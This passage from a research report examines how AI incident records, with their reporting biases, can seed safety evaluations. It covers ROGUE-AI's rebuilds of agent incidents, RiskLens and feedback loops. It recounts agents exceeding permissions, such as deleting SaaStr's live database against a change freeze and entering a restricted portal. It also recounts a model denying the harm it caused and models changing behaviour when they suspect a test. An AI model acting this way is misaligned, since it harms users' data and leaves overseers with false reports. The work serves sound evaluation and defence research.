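If the reporting probability changes, the trend in records is wrong by the same factor.

The AIID's matches for self-harm rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated number of bad responses rose only 1.7-fold, so the number of records per bad response must have risen about 3.6-fold. This figure is very rough because there were only two matches in 2024, but it suggests that more than half of the growth in matches came from a change in what people noticed and reported.

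Delays in recording incidents can create a false decline in recent counts. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a harm began with the date a database gave it, where they knew both. The database's date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was more than 485 days later. A count of incidents that began in the past few months will therefore be far too low. The software that Mengesha and colleagues use waits three months after a period ends before counting. If these delays are typical, that is too short to include even half of the incidents from the period's final days.

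*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for this with nowcasting, a technique that estimates how many events have yet to be reported. If past delays suggest that only half of an autumn's incidents are on record by now, an analyst who finds 30 would estimate 60. The paper's model also uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from surges in public attention. This adjustment can overcorrect, because people also search more about a harm when it becomes more common.

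Public attention is especially troublesome because it often grows with use of the technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that more attention leads to more reports, so incidents can seem to rise with use even when they do not. But press coverage tends to fade as AI becomes routine, and the balance between these two effects can shift from year to year.

Changes in who supplies the data can be just as misleading. In Verizon's annual reports, the number of security breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 one year to 50 the next, while the number across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall largely to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data, so they do not treat it as evidence that large companies had become safer.

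The share of events that go unreported can stay stable even when both reporting and the events themselves change. In the study of migrant deaths, that share stayed fairly steady over time, possibly because sources became more likely to record large incidents while the average incident became smaller.

Before trusting a trend, a team can ask how much the reporting probability would have to change to explain all of it. A doubling of records is weak evidence that incidents became more common if press interest could also have doubled. A tenfold rise is stronger evidence, but not conclusive, since publicity probably raised reports about New Zealand's thyroid tablets by far more than tenfold.

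## Turning reported incidents into tests

A well-documented incident shows that a harm can happen outside a laboratory, and an evaluation team can sometimes recreate the situation to test whether other models would fail in the same way.

### The case for testing past failures

McGregor wrote that even well-intentioned developers "fail to imagine what can go wrong" once their own systems are in use. In one of the paper's examples, a social media user posted "good morning", an automatic translation turned it into "attack them", and police arrested the user. Few people designing tests for a translation tool would think of this, but anyone who has read about the case can test whether the tool translates harmless phrases as threats.

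McGregor followed the example of aviation, where investigators record accidents and near accidents in a shared database. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to this practice. But aviation investigators can use flight data, while a news story about an AI failure may contain little more than the outcome.

There is some evidence that incidents reveal harms that designers overlook. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 AIID incidents with the risks that researchers list and those that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany published models. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, 17% of researchers' risks and only 4% of developers' risks. The developers' figure probably reflects copying as much as failure to foresee misuse, since 96% of the risk sections were exact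 duplicates of others. But socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of researchers' risks and only 4% of incidents, so a team that drew only on incidents would see little of them.

The Hugging Face breach is a stronger example. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the behaviour that led to the breach and found that standard alignment tests did not measure most of it. They could reproduce the behaviour only because they knew what to look for.

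Most incident records contain too little detail to be turned into tests. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept only the 68 text chatbot failures for which all or much of the conversation was public. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation and ran both versions through ten moderation systems, which are meant to catch unsafe messages. Seven of the ten missed at least half of the unsafe conversations. The one that caught the most, 76%, also flagged 40% of the safe ones. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the set is too small to use as a quantitative benchmark, but it is large enough to show that many of these systems would have missed well-known failures.

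### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

Other projects collect or replay AI agents' failures without testing what caused them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) labels failures by mechanism but does not rerun them. *Chronicle* (2026) turns recorded failures into tests that can check whether a new safeguard would have blocked the harmful action. A full replay reuses the recorded run, so it cannot show whether a newer model would choose the same action.

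*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents and lets models make the decision again. AI agents do most of the work, starting with a web search that found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

The agents then checked each incident against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 records as they stood and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. Seven records remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A team that copies details from the news can expect to get a fair number wrong.

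Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were suitable for rebuilding because the harm came from an action the agent chose and could be reproduced without retraining a model. For each selected incident, an agent wrote the reported explanation as a causal claim with five parts. In the table's example, from July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

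| Part of the claim | Replit example |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment | A software project during a freeze on changes |
| Hazard | The project's tests use the live database |
| Action | The agent runs the tests |
| Harm | Live records disappear |

Another agent then built an offline copy of the situation. In the Replit copy, a user asks for help with a broken search. A file in the project mentions that the test and live versions share a database, and the tests recreate one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix, as a programmer normally would, wipes 1,206 live records. Wang and colleagues also built a control that is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

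Comparing the two versions gives the hazard's effect on a particular model:

**τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))**

Here h is the harm and H is the hazard. The "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, instead of looking for cases that happen to have it. If τ is above zero, the reported explanation holds for that model. The experimenters estimate τ by subtracting the share of control sessions that ended in harm from the share of incident sessions that did. For example, one rebuild was based on an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health portal. Five models together entered the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions, so the pooled estimate is 14/15 − 0/30, or about 0.93.

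Several checks help keep this comparison valid. A scripted reckless agent must cause harm in the incident version and never in the control. A model from a different vendor checks that ordinary work leads to the hazard and that the builder has not added pressure or hints. After each session, code inspects the files, records and messages to decide whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would be less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

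### What the rebuilt incidents showed

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually three times on each version. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of incident sessions ended in harm, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. In the Replit replication, the models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 sessions.

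Wang and colleagues also report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, but that figure includes older models and revised rebuilds.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five models caused harm in the main runs | 57 |
| Only older or weaker models caused harm, with the rebuild unchanged | 23 |
| A model caused harm in later rounds, typically after changes to the rebuild | 16 |
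| No model caused harm | 12 |

The first three rows add up to 96 of 108, or 89%. The five main models repeated only 57 of the 108, or 53%, in the main runs, and this is the better figure for a team that wants to know how many past failures still matter. But the revisions were reasonable, because some agents needed more turns to reach the harmful step, and some reports had left out a detail of the product, such as that it displayed images in the agent's replies. The controls received the same changes.

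A replication in which none of the five models caused harm is weak evidence that they are safe, because most replications had only 15 incident sessions. If agents made a mistake in 1% of such sessions, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no mistakes in 15.

The results also depend on which model builds the test. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original tests, only six of the new versions gave the same result as the originals on whether the incident repeated. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the originals, so the versions differed mainly in which incidents repeated. A team should therefore hesitate to drop a harm from its portfolio because one rebuilt test failed to reproduce it.

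Researchers can rebuild some incidents only in part. For the Hugging Face breach, Wang and colleagues put 70 agents in separate containers and withheld the key that half of them needed. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 stuck agents used the board to ask for help. When the file listed a read-only copy of the board instead, none of 70 agents posted. These results support the account of how the agents began to cooperate, but the break-in depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test could not reproduce.

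A working replication of an incident can also help a team find a fix. Wang and colleagues took the replications in which models had most often repeated the harm and, after each tool output, added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98% across the five models. Repeating the user's rule helped much less than the warning.

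The tests are cheap enough to run before every release. Each replication cost $3.28 to build and run on all five models, and running the whole set on one model cost between $0.54 and $47. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same replications. It avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made. The comparison leaves out another 30 replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on them.

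### Why the results are not frequencies

ROGUE-AI shows that the mechanisms behind many reported incidents still work on recent models. It cannot show how often those incidents happen, because every incident session contains the hazard by design. Suppose a model causes harm in 25% of sessions in which the tests share a live database. The model would cause this harm in one real session in 400 if one in 100 has such a database, but in one in 400,000 if only one in 100,000 does. The test result is the same in both cases, so the team would need data on real use to know which is closer to the truth.

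The average across replications also doesn't reflect any real mix of incidents. Of the 72 incidents with realized harm, 62 were no-adversary failures, in which the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, but 60 of the 108 replications involve an attacker. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 72 incidents raises Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate from 19% to about 24% and lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 33% to about 30%.

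Of the 89 demonstrations that researchers staged on real products, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads. Only two of the 72 incidents with realized harm involved it. A team that took its scenarios from researchers' demonstrations would therefore test heavily for prompt injection and could miss the kind of mistake that wiped SaaStr's database. The real gap may be smaller than the gap in these counts, because victims can overlook stolen data much more easily than a deleted database.

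Harm rates varied with the kind of attack as well as with its presence:

| Model | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious tool or package |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did worse with no attacker than with prompt injection, though for DeepSeek's model the difference was only one percentage point. Malicious tools and packages caused the most harm by far, so these results are no reason to stop testing for attackers.

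### Which incidents get rebuilt

Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 suitable incidents into 38 classes by where the agent worked and what went wrong. They ranked the incidents in each class by strength of evidence. A company's own post-mortem ranked highest, followed by a vendor's confirmation, an official security notice, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and finally news coverage alone. They took the top one or two incidents from each class and later added others from the same classes.

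Choosing tests by class limits the effect of heavy reporting. The largest class has 27 incidents and 14 classes have only one, but the largest does not get 27 times as many tests. A kind of failure that nobody reported still has no class, and Wang and colleagues call the 38 classes a lower bound.

Ranking incidents by evidence makes sense when the aim is to rebuild them. Sidhu and colleagues note that finding an incident's cause takes records of how users interacted with the system, what the agent did and how its permissions changed. Most of the 12 incidents that ROGUE-AI never reproduced lacked that kind of information. But the ranking also favours incidents described in company post-mortems over those reported by victims who know only that their files are gone. Anthropic's products or models were involved in 53 of the 253 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, and Wang and colleagues suspect that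 these counts reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. A secretive company's agents could fail just as often but lead to far fewer tests.

### Whether models already know the answers

A famous incident may appear in a model's training data, which could make the model behave more carefully in a test than in an unfamiliar situation. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models identified the right one for only 12 of the 108. Seven of those 12 had reproduced with a matched control in the main runs, compared with 48 of the other 96, so the recognized incidents did not reproduce noticeably less often.

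With only 12 recognized cases, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. Training on coverage of the Replit incident could also have made a model more cautious with shared databases, even if the model couldn't name the incident. Because the replications are now public, developers may train later models on them. A team that reuses these tests for years should change the details and keep some versions private.

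A model can also realize that it is being tested without recognizing the incident. Slocum and colleagues found that this happened often in their rebuild of the Hugging Face breach. In one run, a model concluded that it was facing a test of its abilities and then tried more creative hacks. Awareness of a test can therefore make behaviour worse as well as better, so a team cannot assume that its results understate the danger.

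### Starting from expert guidance

A team can also let experts choose the categories and use incidents only to write the scenarios. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) derived six categories of risk from five guidelines by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations. The categories were education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. Kong then searched the AIID and AIAAIC for harms that the guidelines had missed. Of about 250 incidents, 90 were relevant, and most of these fitted the six categories.

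This mildly challenges the case for seeding, because incidents may add few new categories in a field where specialists have thought hard about what can go wrong. Kong attributes the overlap to the extreme nature of the reported cases, which suggests that the databases could be missing subtler harms to children. The guidelines could have missed some of these harms too.

The incidents had much more influence on the individual tests. Kong took 13 incidents in which a student or teenager used an AI system for education and had a language model write five harmful requests for each. Of the 65 requests, 37 were about cheating, because most of the 13 incidents involved it. Another 12 were about a lack of critical thinking, 11 about inaccurate knowledge and five about academic stress. Expert guidance had determined the coverage, but the weights within the education category still depended on which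 incidents the news had reported.

Kong used the requests, along with 65 safe ones, to test three versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The three versions caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe requests. Two of them labelled as safe a request for a way to cheat on a maths test. Some of these misses may occur because definitions of "unsafe" differ. Llama Guard's standard categories cover dangers such as violence and self-harm, but not cheating. Kong acknowledges that what counts as unsafe is still vague and that no experts took part directly. Teachers could help decide which requests a chatbot should refuse, and whether cheating should make up more than half of the tests.

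### Matching old incidents to a new product

A new product has no incidents of its own, so its developers have to decide which failures of other products could also happen to it. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 AIAAIC incidents for the most relevant ones. It compares the product with each incident on eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. Each matching feature adds a learned weight to the incident's score, and so does similarity between the two descriptions. The type of technology has the largest weight. The tool then shows the developers the five highest-scoring incidents.

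RiskLens sometimes matches a product with an incident from a different field. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it recommended an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations and account details. A search based only on similar wording recommended a dispute over the images Adobe used to train its image generator, which is much less useful to a team worried about leaking customers' data.

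GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those from a simple text search in 86.2% of 246 pairs, and in 85.3% of pairs for products that appeared after the training data ended. However, Tang and colleagues had also used relevance scores from GPT-4o to train RiskLens, which may have biased the comparison in its favor. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 pairs, which is some reassurance. But the comparison shows only that RiskLens does better than a simple text search. Nobody checked whether the recommended failures later happened to the products.

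Tang and colleagues also had 21 people with AI experience try the tool. These users rated their risk plans more highly afterwards, but there was no control group, and an hour or two of thinking about risks might have had the same effect. One user pointed out that a privacy incident would not apply to a company that already had its customers' informed consent. Others wanted the tool to account for local law, vulnerable groups and whether a fix was feasible. Tang and colleagues added 13 features to cover such points, and GPT-4o then chose RiskLens in 91.4% of pairs, up from 86.2%. They had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise does not show how much the new features helped.

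RiskLens ranks the entries in AIAAIC and by default returns the top five, even if none of them fits the product well. If a new product's most likely harm has never made the news, the tool will miss it and return five others. A team can use those five as prompts for its own thinking. Before building a test from one, it should check that the conditions behind the original failure also exist in its product.

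## How reporting bias enters a set of evaluations

Even if a team recreates every incident accurately, its set of evaluations can still be skewed. Reporting bias can affect which categories the set covers, how many cases each category has, which users and languages appear in the scenarios, and what counts as a failure.

Suppose a team is testing a chatbot that gives medical advice and finds 20 relevant incident records. Twelve are about self-harm, six about dangerous doses and two about leaked conversations. None is about patients who put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot reassured them, since few people would trace a late diagnosis back to a chat. If the team copies these proportions into a suite of 100 tests, 60 will cover self-harm and none will cover delayed care. If all 20 records involve Americans writing in English, the tests probably will too. If each record describes one shocking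 reply, the team may score replies one at a time and miss a chatbot whose replies get slightly less careful with every message.

### Categories, case counts, languages and definitions

A missing category is the hardest of these problems to notice because no result from the suite will reveal it. Gaikwad (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Recent studies reported that automated attackers find more weaknesses on safety benchmarks than human testers do, at lower cost, and some readers concluded that human testers were becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad replies that the studies measured how thoroughly each attacker searched a list of harms that developers had fixed in advance, and no attacker can find a harm that isn't on that list.

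The number of cases in each category can decide which model looks safer. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks. Two of these were AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether it breaks rules to hit a performance target. The table gives two models' scores and each model's average under different weights. Higher scores mean a model is less safe.

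| Model | AgentHarm | ODCV-Bench | 60% AgentHarm, 40% ODCV-Bench | 40% AgentHarm, 60% ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Gemini looks safer with the first set of weights and Kimi with the second. Li and colleagues don't average the scores, and the margins of error are too wide to tell which model is safer. But a team that based its weights on incident counts could reverse the order of these two models without any new information about either.

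Scenarios based on incident records can end up in the same language as those records. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organizations. Gaikwad tested a current open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and found that non-English prompts produced harms that English benchmarks had missed.

A team's definition of failure determines which events it counts. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of vulnerabilities in their products. More than a third of the companies had no channel for such reports. The policies that mentioned AI usually accepted reports of exposed data or copied models. They rarely accepted reports of hallucinations, or of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Yet most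 of the 320 AIID incidents that the researchers linked to these companies involved harmful content. Teams will therefore tend to define failure as a security breach if they base their tests on bug reports, and as a bad answer if they base them on the news.

### Harms that leave few records because safeguards work

A harm can also have few records because developers test for it and block it. *The Agent Incident Registry* points out that people seldom report when a safeguard works. If a team stops testing for a harm because the count is low, the harm may become more common.

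Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a year for help with secretly tracking someone's phone. It refuses 99.9% of them and helps with the other 1,000. If each of those 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of becoming an incident record, the database will gain about one record a year. Seeing only one record, the team drops its 50 tests for stalking. Then a new version of the model refuses only 90% of the requests, so it helps with 100,000. The database would eventually gain about 100 records, but only after the harm had happened. The 50 tests would have had a 99.5% chance of catching at least one failure before release.

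Mengesha and colleagues recommend continued monitoring even when a harm's rate is falling, because a failure of the existing controls could quickly reverse the trend. A team can sometimes still cut tests. In the example, 30 tests would have had a 96% chance of catching the change. Before cutting, the team could run the tests with the safeguard switched off. If failures jump, the low count was at least partly due to the safeguard.

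Companies' own enforcement figures can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a problem appear to grow when a company has built a better detector. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the number of accounts a company bans or child-abuse reports it files reflects how much it has invested in detection.

### The feedback loop between tests and records

Tests also produce new records. Researchers publish the failures they find, some databases record them, and many teams keep their own lists. If a team uses those records to choose what to test next, an early bias can last indefinitely.

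Suppose harms A and B are equally common, but the records contain 60 cases of A and 40 of B. The team runs 100 tests each round. For both harms, one test in ten finds a failure, and the team adds every failure to the records. The table shows the expected number of records for A and B under three rules.

| How the team divides its tests | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | A's share after 10 rounds |
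|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 66 and 44 | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| 80 tests to the harm with more records | 68 and 42 | 140 and 60 | 70% |
| All 100 tests to the harm with more records | 70 and 40 | 160 and 40 | 80% |

Under the proportional rule, the expected split stays at 60/40 in every round. After ten rounds the team has twice as many records, which may make it more confident, but the new records repeat the original bias. If the leading harm gets more than its proportional share of tests, the gap grows.

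This problem is familiar from predictive policing, in which police use software based on past crime records to decide where to send officers. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac studied drug crime in Oakland, California. In 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. The comparison assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, according to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG).

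Lum and Isaac gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold such software. It mostly flagged the areas that already had too many arrests on record. They then ran a simulation in which officers discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these crimes entered the data, the gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the flagged areas and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

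Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. They imagined an urn with red balls for crimes on record in one area and black balls for crimes in another. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where an officer goes and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting numbers:

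**long-run share of red ~ Beta(red balls at the start, black balls at the start)**

With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the long-run share of red averages 60% and has a 95% chance of falling between about 50% and 69%. With only 6 red and 4 black, the average is the same, but the range widens to about 30% to 86%. A team that starts with a few records could settle on very different splits by chance.

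A small difference in rates eventually has an extreme effect. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, the model ends up sending them only to the second. The process can also be very slow to correct a bad start. If harm A has 60 records and a 10% failure rate, and harm B has 40 records and an 11% rate, the team would need roughly 65,000 tests before B had as many records as A. After that, A would gradually lose nearly all its tests, even though it is almost as common as B.

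Outside reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on which harms the team tests for. If accurate outside reports count as much as the team's own findings in the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the less common harm about 46% of the tests, close to its correct share of 48%. But AI incident reports are often a poor guide to how common a harm is. If outsiders report two equally common harms in a ratio of 60 to 40, the split of tests again settles at 60/40.

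Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to findings from places that get more visits. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, analysts would discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates. An evaluation team can more simply divide the number of failures by the number of tests. Six failures in 60 tests and four in 40 are both 10%, so the team's results give no reason to favour A.

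Dividing the number of failures by the number of tests won't correct the bias if testers search harder for some harms than others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) notes that officers tend to be more vigilant in an area that software has flagged. Similarly, testers who have spent years on prompt injection know better attacks, so they will probably find more failures per test than they would for a harm they have just begun to study.

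The feedback loop is also weaker for some harms. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used crimes whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. It warns that feedback is a greater risk with victimless crimes such as drug offences. By analogy, the owner of a deleted database may complain even if no one is testing for deletions, but no one may record that a model will write malware until a researcher tests for it.

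### Who supplies the records of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* shows how much a collection of incidents can depend on who publishes them. Its 487 records of failures involving AI agents were merged from 602 candidates, found by searching 17 kinds of source, including security notices, court records and the press. Each record is labelled by how it became public and whether harm actually occurred.

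| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A no-adversary failure | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness disclosed to a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realized harm appears in 179 of the 202 field records in the first two rows, but in only five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of records with harm therefore depends mostly on how much researchers publish compared with victims and journalists.

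The registry's main sample contains the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 81 of them (24%) involved realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved realized harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Agents would therefore look more dangerous by this measure if the site had never existed, even if they behaved the same way.

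The mix of sources can also create a false pattern. Only 8% of the main sample's records about assistants, the least independent systems, involved realized harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This doesn't mean that autonomy makes harm nearly seven times as likely, because disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may well increase risk, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

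The registry's creators then used it to audit InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark of 1,054 test cases. InjecAgent pairs each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in what a tool returns. The registry divides agents into 12 "surfaces", or kinds of product and component. InjecAgent's cases cover workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents, but none of the other nine surfaces, such as consumer chatbots and systems of several agents.

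The more important gap is that every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, while the registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker. To cover these, a team would need tests that change the agent's workload, its permissions or the state of its files without adding malicious text. The team could pair each test with a control that removes only the hazard, as Wang and colleagues do.

InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, and the audit doesn't criticize how well it does that. The problem arises when a team treats a good InjecAgent score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. The count of three surfaces depends partly on judgment, because the benchmark runs in a generic test system and the auditors had to decide which products its tools resembled.

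The registry's creators state explicitly that their record counts do not determine benchmark priorities. The 92 failures that involved no adversary are a good reason to include tests without one, but not to give those tests 92/487, or 19%, of the budget. The creators also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it could benefit if customers think existing tests are inadequate. Anyone can check that InjecAgent's cases all involve attackers, but the registry's labels are harder to check because the second reviewer could see the first person's labels, which made it impossible to measure independent agreement.

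### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They took 1,143 from the OECD's AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. AIM depends on the news and supplied 86% of the incidents, so the collection largely depends on the news too. They excluded duplicates but warn that the databases may still record related events separately.

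Jiao and colleagues coded 316 incidents as sexualization and 131 as sexual exploitation, together a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. A team that copied these proportions would run four times as many tests for sexualization as for compulsive use. They warn against reading the ranking this way, because slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot are underreported.

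In their codebook, fourteen types of harm to individuals had no incidents, including desensitization, stigmatization and impersonation. News selection probably explains some of these gaps, but the coding rules may explain others. Each incident could have only one code for harm to an individual. When students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates, the coders recorded this as sexualization, so any stigma the girls suffered doesn't appear in the counts. The codebook also had separate entries for "emotional distress", with 36 incidents, and "anxiety / distress", with none. A team that finds an empty category should check how the coders used similar ones before deciding that the harm is rare.

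Two other cases show how a narrow definition of failure can miss serious harm. A 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule, so a test that scores each message separately could miss it. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A test of the detector would count this as one false alarm, but it did so much damage because nobody had to confirm it before the police responded.

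Jiao and colleagues attribute 779 incidents, or 59%, mainly to the way people and organizations deployed or governed a system, and only 196 to the model's own behaviour. These figures are provisional because the coders' agreement about causes was too low for firm conclusions. The researchers ran no benchmark and did not record which company supplied each system. The incidents support the "unsafe in practice" half of the paper's title, but "safe by benchmark" is an inference, since the paper doesn't show that any of these systems had passed a safety benchmark.

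### How other test suites choose their harms

Existing benchmarks also have large gaps, which a team would inherit if it used them instead of incidents to try to avoid reporting bias. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they test.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with tests that the designers set in advance | 170 |
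| New versions of risks that researchers partly understand | 33 |
| Problems known elsewhere in machine learning that safety tests usually ignore | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

Only 38% of the benchmarks grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard, and only 34% were explicit about the limits of what they covered. 68% relied on single exchanges with a model, so they are poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up over a long conversation. Designers who learn about risks from the news, or from papers that cite the news, can also bring reporting bias into a benchmark even if they use no incident records.

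Yu and colleagues took another approach in a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They used a national survey of young people to estimate the relative frequency of different problems. The survey has its own errors, but it can capture problems that no journalist, lawyer or database editor has heard about.

Li and colleagues looked more closely at 40 benchmarks for AI agents. They classified each by what pushes the agent towards unsafe behaviour.

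| Source of pressure | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Malicious content in the agent's environment | 13 |
| Other agents | 9 |
| The task or its incentives | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

The field as a whole is less one-sided than InjecAgent, since 14 of the 40 benchmarks put pressure on the agent through its task or test for its own harmful tendencies. But none of the 40 focuses mainly on robustness, including whether an agent acts on something it has made up or whether one small error spreads through a long plan. Li and colleagues suspect that such failures are among the most common in real use.

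Incidents can help fill gaps in what evaluations cover. When an agent's working memory fills up, the system often summarizes earlier material to make room. The summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent may then do something destructive. Li and colleagues report that this has happened in incidents, yet none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it. Seven focus on memory, but they overwhelmingly test deliberate attacks. This supports a concern Kong describes, that categories based on theory or regulation can miss failures in deployed systems.

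Avoiding incident records doesn't remove the language problem either. Li and colleagues found that the benchmarks' definitions of harm are overwhelmingly Western and centred on English. They also found that nobody had validated the benchmarks' results against real incident data, so a low failure rate may be a poor guide to harm after release.

Li and colleagues compared how their four benchmarks ranked models on safety and found no more agreement than expected by chance. Some disagreement is reasonable, because refusing a harmful request and resisting a hidden instruction are different skills. But GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every case on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. A difference that large suggests the test setup or scoring may also be responsible. A team should look at individual failures before it trusts either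 score.

### A checklist for auditing a portfolio

Ideally, someone who didn't build the tests would do these checks, because the people who chose the categories are the least likely to notice what is missing.

1. Write down where each category came from, such as an incident, a law, expert advice or an earlier benchmark. If every category came from incidents, look for harms that build up slowly or that victims can't recognize.
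2. List the harms that the portfolio leaves out and give a reason for each. "We found no records" is not enough of a reason.
3. Read the incident records before counting them. Merge duplicates and separate realized harm from demonstrations. Then recount without the largest source, and again without the ten largest. If the order of the harms changes, don't use the counts to set weights.
4. Recalculate the overall result with equal weights and with any other weights that a reasonable person might choose. If a different model comes out ahead, or the decision to release changes, report the results separately for each harm.
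5. Sort the tests by whether the trigger is an attacker, a user with harmful intentions or an ordinary task. An agent that will mostly do ordinary work needs a substantial number of tests with no attacker.
6. Compare the ages, countries and languages in the scenarios with those of the people who will use or be affected by the system. Ask fluent speakers to write some of the tests from scratch, since a translated prompt may describe a situation that only makes sense in America.
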